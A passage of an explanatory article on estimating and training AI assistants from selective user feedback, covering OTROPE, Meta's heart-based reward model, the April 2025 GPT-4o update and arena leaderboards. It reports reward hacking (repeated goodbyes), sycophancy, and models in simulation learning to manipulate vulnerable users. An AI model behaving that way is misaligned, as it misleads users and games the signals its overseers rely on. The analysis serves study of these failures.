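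In their example, the old system always shows three items in the same order, and users click them with probabilities of 80, 50 and 20 percent. The new system shows that order only 10 percent of the time, so ordinary weights cover only a tenth of the orderings it shows. Users would click the third item 48 percent of the time under the new system, compared with 20 percent under the old one, so each logged click on that item gets a weight of 0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4.

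For the estimate to be unbiased, every item that users might click under the new ranking must have some chance of a click under the old one. An item's value after a click, such as the chance of a purchase, must not depend on the other items in the list. In simulations where the old system was completely predictable, the method had much smaller errors than ordinary weighting, even when the researchers moderately violated the second condition. But some bias remained in a test with viewing data from the video app Kuaishou and simulated clicks, where both systems were predictable. The old system showed each user only six of ten videos, so the other four had no chance of a click.

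An assistant usually shows one answer, so the tenant who receives a polite letter cannot choose a firm one. The method might work for answers that list options, such as ten restaurants, if the product records which ones users open. Even then, it could evaluate only new orderings of restaurants the old model had already suggested.

### Borrowing ratings from similar answers

*OTROPE*, a method for text by Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, doesn't need two models to write the same words. It starts with old answers that people have judged and a larger set of answers from the new model that nobody has judged. A company can usually get the latter by running the new model on stored prompts. The method then has four steps:

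1. An automated judge, made of one or more language models, scores all the answers.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a point in space, so that similar ones lie close together.
3. The method chooses weights for the old answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It minimizes the total distance that weight would have to move to turn one cloud of points into the other, a calculation known as optimal transport.
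4. It averages the judge's scores for the new answers and corrects them by the judge's weighted error on the old ones.

As a formula,

estimate = average judge score of new answers + Σ wᵢ × (human judgmentᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

Suppose a judge approves 80 percent of a new model's letters. On old letters, its approval rate was 10 points too high for long letters and 2 points too high for short ones. Long letters make up 20 percent of the old letters and 70 percent of the new ones. Averaging the judge's errors over the old letters would lower the estimate by 3.6 points. Weighting the errors to match the new mix would lower it by 7.6 points, to 72.4 percent.

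Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two public data sets of human preferences, where they could calculate the true share of comparisons that each target model won. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Target | Importance weights alone | Judge, plain correction | Judge, importance-weighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
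| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers | 26.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

OTROPE did best in every row, but an error of 5 or 10 points can be larger than the difference between two releases. The researchers also had to estimate the importance weights with a trained classifier, because the models' token probabilities were unavailable. A company with access to both models could calculate the weights exactly, but with long answers they would probably still be too uneven to help.

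When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple counts of words and word pairs, the error for GPT-4 fell from 4.9 to 1.3 points. With a different way of combining the judges, the same change raised the error from 2.9 to 11.4 points. It is therefore unclear how much of the method's success comes from comparing meanings.

The theory behind OTROPE requires old answers in every region of the space where new answers fall. This is much easier to satisfy than overlap in exact wording, but the log of a model whose answers vary little may still not meet it. If the old log contains only polite letters, the nearest neighbors of a firm letter are polite ones, and the method will use them anyway because its weights always add up to 1. An analyst should therefore check how far the weights had to move, since a long distance means that the old ratings come from rather different answers.

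The judge's errors must also be similar for answers with similar embeddings. Two letters that differ only in whether they give the landlord 14 or 41 days to pay would have almost the same embedding, even though one might be legally wrong. If the judge misses such mistakes, and the new model makes them more often than the old one, the correction won't account for them. The researchers prove that the estimate is still reliable if the judge is accurate enough, but in that case the old ratings are hardly needed.

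The proven bound on the error shrinks slowly with more data, in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of judged answers and d describes how many independent ways the answers vary. With d = 10, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many judgments. The theory also assumes that the judged answers are a random sample, but the answers that users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not.

### Different guesses about the same unseen letters

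Suppose an old log contains only polite letters, which satisfied 80 percent of tenants, and a new model would write polite letters half the time and firm ones the other half. Each method has to give the firm letters some value:

| Method | What it assumes about firm letters | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | They satisfy nobody | 40% |
| Importance weights divided by their sum | They satisfy as many tenants as polite ones | 80% |
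| Grouping by meaning, with all requests for a deposit in one group | Tone makes no difference | 80% |
| Reward model that learned from other requests that firmness costs 10 points | Firmness costs as much in letters to landlords | 75% |
| OTROPE, with a judge that approves 85% of polite letters and 65% of firm ones | The judge is as overgenerous with firm letters as with polite ones, by 5 points | 70% |
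| No assumption | They could satisfy nobody or everybody | 40–90% |

More polite letters would not narrow the range in the last row, and a more sophisticated method does not make any of the other rows more believable. Honest ratings of 400 randomly chosen firm letters would be enough to estimate the new model's satisfaction rate to within about 2 points, if the rate for polite letters is already well known. To get those ratings, the company would have to show firm letters to some tenants, for instance by deliberately varying its answers.

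## What happens when a model is trained on selected feedback

Suppose a company does vary its answers and collects reactions to firm letters as well as polite ones. Training on those reactions can still go wrong, because a reward model trained on clicks learns the chance of a click. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the score for an answer M to a prompt X estimates

P(thumbs-up | X, M) = q(X, M) × r+(X, M).

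An answer can raise the score by satisfying more users or by making satisfied users more likely to click. A plain letter to the landlord might satisfy 90 percent of tenants, of whom 0.1 percent click, for a score of 0.09 percent. A letter that states the wrong notice period but comes with warm encouragement might satisfy 70 percent, of whom 0.3 percent click, for a score of 0.21 percent. A perfectly accurate reward model would therefore score the worse letter more than twice as high, and more data would not change that.

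Counting thumbs-down as well doesn't solve the problem, because the share of positive ratings also depends on how often happy and unhappy users leave ratings. An answer can raise that share by making unhappy users less likely to leave a thumbs-down, for instance with an apology and a friendly sign-off.

Training then shifts the assistant toward high-scoring answers. In one method, *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N answers to each prompt and engineers train it on the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 percent of answers contain warm encouragement and always score higher than answers without it. With N = 4, the share among the selected answers is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. If the model copies the selected answers exactly, the share reaches 15 percent after a second round and 47 percent after a third. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which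 slows the shift but doesn't change its direction.

Once the company releases the new model, the next log consists of that model's answers. Those answers include fewer plain letters, so the next reward model is trained on less evidence about how tenants would react to them.

The same process can produce *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers. This can happen even if sycophantic answers don't score well on average. If 20 of 100 answers endorse a user's false belief, but three of the five highest-scoring answers do, training toward those five raises the share that endorse it from 20 to 60 percent.

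### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues applied this kind of training to the hearts that users leave on about 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages, often in companionable chats and personal writing. They collected a million messages, labeled those with a heart 1 and the rest 0, and trained a reward model to predict the label. A message without a heart therefore counted as a negative example, whatever the user's reason for not leaving one.

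The training data included enough messages with hearts to make up 10 percent of the total. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 and gives the reward model more positive examples to learn from. But those examples are no more representative, because they still come from the same kinds of users and conversations.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. A ten-percentage-point increase in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7 percent lower odds.

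These effects are small. For someone with a 50 percent chance of staying, 8 percent higher odds means a 52 percent chance. If the ratio is the share of messages with a heart, a ten-point difference is a hundred times the average rate, so the analysis mostly compares a few enthusiasts with everyone else. People who want company from a chatbot may leave hearts and return regardless of how good its answers are.

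Another worry was that hearts come from separate conversations, while reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt. To test this, the researchers took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 percent less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs. But every answer in the test had a label, and the researchers picked which ones to keep at random, so the test doesn't show what happens when users choose what to label.

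### What the 0.95 correlation validates

The researchers also checked whether the reward model could predict the results of live tests. They had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's predicted chance of a heart for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried the versions. The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only ten versions, but the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is still about 0.8.

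The correlation shows that the reward model predicts hearts well, but it could be just as high if hearts had nothing to do with whether the answers helped anyone. The evidence that hearts reflect something more lasting comes from the retention analysis and is much weaker. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from nonfactual answers, and they warn that, used alone, it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

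Meta had not directly trained any of those ten versions to attract hearts. A reward model can predict well for such models but fail once training starts to exploit its errors, so the live test of models trained on its scores was harder to pass.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

For that test, Meta trained three versions of Llama 3, its 70-billion-parameter language model. All three used one reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and another for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Both of these relied on annotators' judgments. Two versions also used the heart score, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

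| | No heart score | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in predicted heart score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million messages without the heart score, 1,097 with the smaller weight and 1,280 with the larger one. The statistical test treated every message as independent, although one person can send many. The smaller gain (p = 0.034) could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one is much less likely to be.

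Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The formula for votes between two answers gives a better idea of the size. Under that formula, the helpfulness model predicts that the original version's answer would win about 56 percent of the time at the larger weight, where the gap is 0.25 points, and about 52 percent at the smaller weight.

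Safety suffered partly because people seldom react with a heart when an assistant refuses a request, even when the refusal is justified. The reward model therefore gave some justified refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but this hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

The researchers read the answers and found that training on hearts had made the tone more cheerful. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight overused farewells such as "bye, sending love!" and, when a user typed gibberish, said goodbye turn after turn. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were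 twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, so training produced more goodbyes.

The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28 percent gain. Even if adding it doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, using it in another 2.1 percent of messages would raise the total by only about 2 percent. Shorter conversations could matter more, because the test measured hearts per message. If a user leaves one heart either way and the conversation shrinks from ten messages to eight, the number of hearts per message rises by 25 percent. Han and colleagues do not report hearts per user, or whether more people came back to the heart-trained versions.

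Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which were already among the uses that attracted the most hearts. The test shows that training on hearts can produce more hearts, but not that a tenant with a legal problem got a better letter. The lower helpfulness scores suggest that her letter may have been worse.

### Why another Meta team avoided direct training on clicks

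Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the team's main reward model about which versions were better. Nevertheless, the team found them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

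- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and click on the final answer instead. The predictions therefore favor long answers over questions. An assistant trained on them might not ask the tenant where she lives, although the notice period depends on it.
- Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict clicks by recognizing the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
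- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer.

All four problems can arise even if every user who clicks is right about the answer, because they concern when and where people click.

The team trained its main reward model on feedback from trained annotators instead, but this did not fully prevent problems. Version 12 of the characters scored higher than its predecessor under one reward model on 70.7 percent of prompts from real users, but on only 43.7 percent of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterward aimed to keep such win rates below 65 percent.

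A model can also pick up old habits from the logged conversations that engineers use as prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis before the reward model scored the text, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversations. A company that corrects its reward model may therefore have to clean its prompts too.

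### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the model did well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

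*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the live test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model too readily prolonged conversations and validated users.

The live test couldn't settle this disagreement because it measured approval and usage, and training had already rewarded approval. OpenAI randomly assigned users to the new model, so the test could show that the update caused more approval, but a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong decision.

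OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from the internal investigation, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

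A modest change in weights could have a large effect. For example, suppose agreeing with a user's bad idea lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the main signal and raises it by 2 points on the thumbs signal, and the two weights add up to 1. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, agreeing changes the total by −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so training discourages it. At a weight of 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

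It remains unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained with all the other changes but without that signal. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. If OpenAI first added the thumbs signal in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. The published account also doesn't show whether users in general liked agreement or whether the users who liked it were more likely to click than those who didn't.

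Average approval can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. If manipulation raised approval in that group from 50 to 90 percent, a live test would show overall approval improving by 0.8 percentage points. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior but not how often it does so in real products.

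### Thumbs-up for potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, studies real users' conversations with Claude. It defines *disempowerment potential* as the potential to give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for replaced value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions against the user's values.

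In the separate sample of rated conversations, those flagged for moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of potential and across topics, so the difference wasn't just because flagged conversations were more often about relationships or health.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. They were well below average when users had apparently adopted someone else's value judgments or acted against their own values. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that they regretted sending them. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

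This contrast comes partly from how the researchers defined the categories. They often identified harmful actions and value judgments by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice rate it poorly. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which pleased people make. Still, someone who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to give a thumbs-down, and better rating buttons would not change that.

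The study's caution about who leaves ratings also applies here. Anthropic's summary of the study adds that people are more likely to rate conversations that are notably helpful or bad, so both extremes are probably overrepresented. The analysis also applied each rating to the whole conversation, and it couldn't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

To test how a reward model treats disempowering answers, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that might invite them and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. This reward model therefore favored such answers less than the raw thumbs ratings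 would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Selection and mistaken approval

Two separate problems can make harmful answers look good: selection, where the people who rate an answer differ from those who don't, and mistaken approval, where people sincerely like an answer that leaves them worse off. Correcting for selection can at best recover the average of Y, true satisfaction. Identifying mistaken approval also requires a further quantity, B, which is 1 if the answer left the user better off and 0 if not.

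Suppose 1,000 tenants receive flattering advice that their case is unbeatable, and 1,000 similar tenants receive frank advice about its weaknesses. The flattering advice immediately satisfies 800 tenants, but only 400 end up better off. The frank advice immediately satisfies 700, and 700 end up better off. Of the tenants satisfied with the flattering advice, 4 percent click a feedback button, compared with 2 percent of all the other tenants.

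A month later, the company asks all 2,000 tenants whether they are better off. After flattering advice, 4 percent of those it helped reply, but only 1 percent of the others do, because most have stopped using the product. After frank advice, 2 percent reply regardless of the outcome. Everyone who replies is right about how things turned out:

| | Flattering advice | Frank advice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval among those who rate | 89% | 70% |
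| Immediate approval among all users | 80% | 70% |
| Better off, among those who reply a month later | 73% | 70% |
| Better off, among all users | 40% | 70% |

The frank advice scores higher only in the last row. If the company collected an immediate rating from every tenant, it would remove the selection effect, but the flattering advice would still lead by 10 points. If it waited for the outcome but relied on whoever replied, it would avoid mistaken approval, but the flattering advice would still lead by 3 points. A reward model trained on any of the first three rows would make the assistant more flattering.

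However, it can be hard to tell when approval is mistaken. In one prompt from the Claude study, a user with a deadline and a pile of laundry hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader classified the first answer as disempowering, and the reward model scored it almost a point higher. Many people would also prefer the first answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and users may have good reasons for deferring when the decision is small.

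The case is clearer when users would reject the answer if they knew more, as when it supports a false belief or is a letter that cites the wrong law. Experts can check such answers without relying on the user's opinion. To evaluate relationship advice, a company may have to ask people about it later, and would then face the response and attrition problems in the example.

### What companies say about using these signals

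In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if live tests looked good. Unlike reweighting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, these measures don't depend on users noticing the problem.

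By August 2025, OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It didn't describe the change or say that it had stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the April update, which OpenAI withdrew, had apparently made people more likely to return daily, so it would have scored better on this measure than the version it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by year's end.

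For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs-up and replies only as additional scores when choosing among candidate answers for the model to imitate. This puts less pressure on the model than reinforcement learning would, but it still favors answers that users are likely to give a thumbs-up or reply to. The team's goal is engagement, so even a perfect correction for selection would not show whether the characters leave users better off.

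Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying harm across each user's conversations, which could reveal someone returning for instructions day after day even if each conversation ends with a thumbs-up.

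## Public platforms that compare randomly paired models

The people who rate ChatGPT or Claude have mostly chosen to use it, so a company can't fairly compare its ratings with a rival's. Some public websites avoid this problem by picking two models at random and hiding their names until a visitor has judged their answers. The best known, Arena, was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users.

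Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and can continue the conversation before they vote for an answer, call a tie or reject both. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can also pick two models by name, but those votes don't count toward the ranking.

The French government has run a similar site, compar:IA, since October 2024. Visitors need no account and only have to tick a box allowing others to reuse their data (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site then names the two models and estimates how much energy the answers used.

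### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Both sites therefore use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which takes the opponents into account by giving every model one score. The formula is the one that reward models use for pairs of answers, except that the score s now belongs to a whole model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

The sites stretch the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

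odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400), where R is the published score.

A small gap on this scale corresponds to only a slight advantage in votes. In the third week of November 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 4 led Arena with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. The next model had 1,520 and the 22nd had 1,488. By the formula, the leader would win 51 percent of decisive votes against the second model and 56 percent against the 22nd.

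The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69 percent of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 percent.

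When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds of the higher-scoring version winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but a company that uses published scores to compare its new version with its old one will tend to underestimate the difference.

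### Why chance helps

When people choose their own assistant, a model's reputation can confound its ratings by affecting both who uses it and how they judge it. Arena picks two models at random, regardless of the visitor or the prompt, and both answer the same request from the same person. It also hides the models' names during the comparison, so a visitor who distrusts a company can't mark down its model for that reason unless she recognizes the model's style.

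Compar:IA pairs models at random in only some of its battles. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the decisive French votes came from random pairs and 19 percent from pairs that users selected. Most of the rest came from a mode that matches a large model with a small one.

Random pairing does not affect who visits, what they ask or which battles receive a vote. Differences in which battles receive a vote can distort a ranking even if the visitors and their prompts are representative.

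### Battles that end without a vote

Suppose 1,000 visitors compare models A and B, and half prefer each. If 30 percent of those who prefer A vote and 20 percent of those who prefer B do, A gets 150 votes and B gets 100, so A appears to win 60 percent of the time.

As with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, only the ratio of the two voting rates, v_A and v_B, matters:

recorded odds = true odds × (v_A / v_B).

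The scale is so compressed at the top that even a slight difference in voting rates matters. These are the results for two equally good models:

| Voting rate among those who prefer A | Among those who prefer B | A's apparent share | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 points |
| 30% | 28% | 52% | 12 points |
| 30% | 25% | 55% | 32 points |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 70 points |

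A lead of 70 points is much larger than the 39 points between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

Voting rates could differ because some advantages are easier to see than others. If A's letters to landlords look better organized, a visitor can tell at a glance and vote. If B's letters are better because they get the notice period right, the visitor has to look up the law to notice, and may close the page without voting.

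A good fit between the votes and the Bradley-Terry model would not rule out this bias. Suppose the visitors who prefer a given model always vote at the same rate v, whatever its opponent. Then

recorded odds of A over B = e^((s_A + ln v_A) − (s_B + ln v_B)).

The votes fit the formula perfectly, but each model's score is off by ln v. As with unrated answers, the preferences of visitors who did not vote are unknown, so the share of all 1,000 visitors in the example who preferred A could be anywhere from 15 to 90 percent.

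Many prompts on these sites do not lead to a vote. By February 2026, compar:IA had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. The July 2026 data that Zilinskas and colleagues used contain 641,277 turns and about 208,000 reactions, roughly one per three turns. One vote can cover several turns, so the share of conversations with a vote is higher than a third.

Arena's voting rate is harder to estimate. In January 2026, the site reported 60 million conversations a month, more than ten times the 5.5 million text votes that it took about three years to collect. But the 60 million include conversations in modes that don't allow voting. Every battle in the public log from 2023 and 2024 has a vote, so researchers can't use the log to study battles that visitors abandoned.

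### Who visits and what they ask

Compar:IA had recorded more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. It doesn't collect their age, occupation or education, so analysts can't weight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues believe that the visitors lean toward people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through schools and other institutions reinforces this. A national website for digital skills has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026.

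The prompts are unusual too. Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors may write short, simple prompts to test the models instead of asking for help with tasks they need done. The way the site presents itself may also encourage questions about French language and culture. Because the government may publish any prompt, people hesitate to enter confidential or work-related requests, and few prompts concern law, health care or company decisions.

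The published data also omit some of the most realistic requests. Before each release, the team uses a language model to check for personal information and removes every conversation in which the model detects any, about 5 percent of the total. A tenant's request that included her landlord's name and address, for example, would be removed.

Arena describes its visitors as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but its data give little evidence of how many belong to each group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed about 136,000 votes from 2025 and had to group voters by the language of their prompts because the data included no demographic information. A two-week community arena in Basque did collect demographic information. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that about 1,680 people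 took part and most had a university degree.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, say that Arena's users include a disproportionate number of developers, which may explain the many puzzles and math problems they submit. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents.

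Visitors repeat their own prompts and those of other visitors. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena sent to models from their company, Cohere, between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates shrank the data by about 20 percent on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month.

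### Formatting, length and vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues studied which features of an answer are associated with winning on compar:IA. They used about 137,000 votes in which one of the two answers won, and measured only the text on the screen when the visitor voted. Their statistical model gave each of 116 language models its own score, so the estimates don't simply reflect that some models both format heavily and answer well.

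The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on each feature:

| Feature | With formatting features only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
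| Variety of vocabulary | – | +16.8% |

An 11 percent rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 53–47 one. Most of the formatting estimates shrank in the second column because long answers also tend to contain more bold text, headers and lists, which makes the separate contributions hard to estimate. Length seemed to help short answers most, raising the odds by 44.6 percent per standard deviation among answers of below-median length and by 6.3 percent among longer ones.

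Bold text was associated with 30.1 percent higher odds of winning when visitors voted after one message, but only 7.4 percent higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they have more to judge by. But visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

These figures could reflect who votes as well as what people like. If bold text had no effect on preferences, but visitors who preferred the answer with more bold text voted 30 percent of the time and the others 27 percent, bold text would still appear to raise the odds of winning by 11 percent. The study can't separate the two explanations because it covers only battles with a vote.

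### Adjusting for style

Arena and compar:IA both offer rankings that adjust for style. They add the differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f).

Here Δ_f is the difference in a feature such as length or bold text, and γ_f is how strongly that difference predicts the vote. A model's adjusted score estimates how it would do against answers with the same length and formatting as its own. If visitors who prefer well-formatted answers are also more likely to vote, the adjustment removes that bias too. But it doesn't correct the score of a model whose advantages take time to notice for reasons unrelated to length or formatting.

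On compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the research data for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

A prior belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model is not independent evidence for the adjusted ranking. For a better test, the researchers compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on visitors' votes. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

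One possible reason is that good models write well-organized answers. If a letter to a landlord is longer because it cites the relevant law, adjusting for length underrates it. A platform could measure how much of the effect is bias by showing visitors the same answers with randomly varied formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings until somebody does this.

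### Separate rankings for separate tasks

Arena also publishes rankings for particular uses, such as web development and search, and for particular languages. These help readers whose needs differ from the average visitor's. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its battles with model B about programming, and B wins 60 percent of those about letters. If 70 percent of battles concern programming, A wins 54 percent overall. A housing charity that mostly needs letters should still choose B, but it could learn this only from separate rankings.

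Separate rankings also reduce the distortion caused by changes in what people ask. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. The Bradley-Terry model assumes stable conditions, but a language model that Arena retired in 2023 was never compared on the later mix of prompts. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. Visitors' standards also rose over time, although Chen and colleagues found that this hardly affected which model visitors preferred.

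A ranking for a single topic is less precise, because one based on a tenth of the votes has margins of error about three times as wide. It also can't correct for requests that people never bring to the site. Law and justice account for only 3.5 percent of the topic labels on compar:IA, and someone in a dispute with a landlord may be unwilling to describe it on a website that publishes prompts.

### Private tests before release

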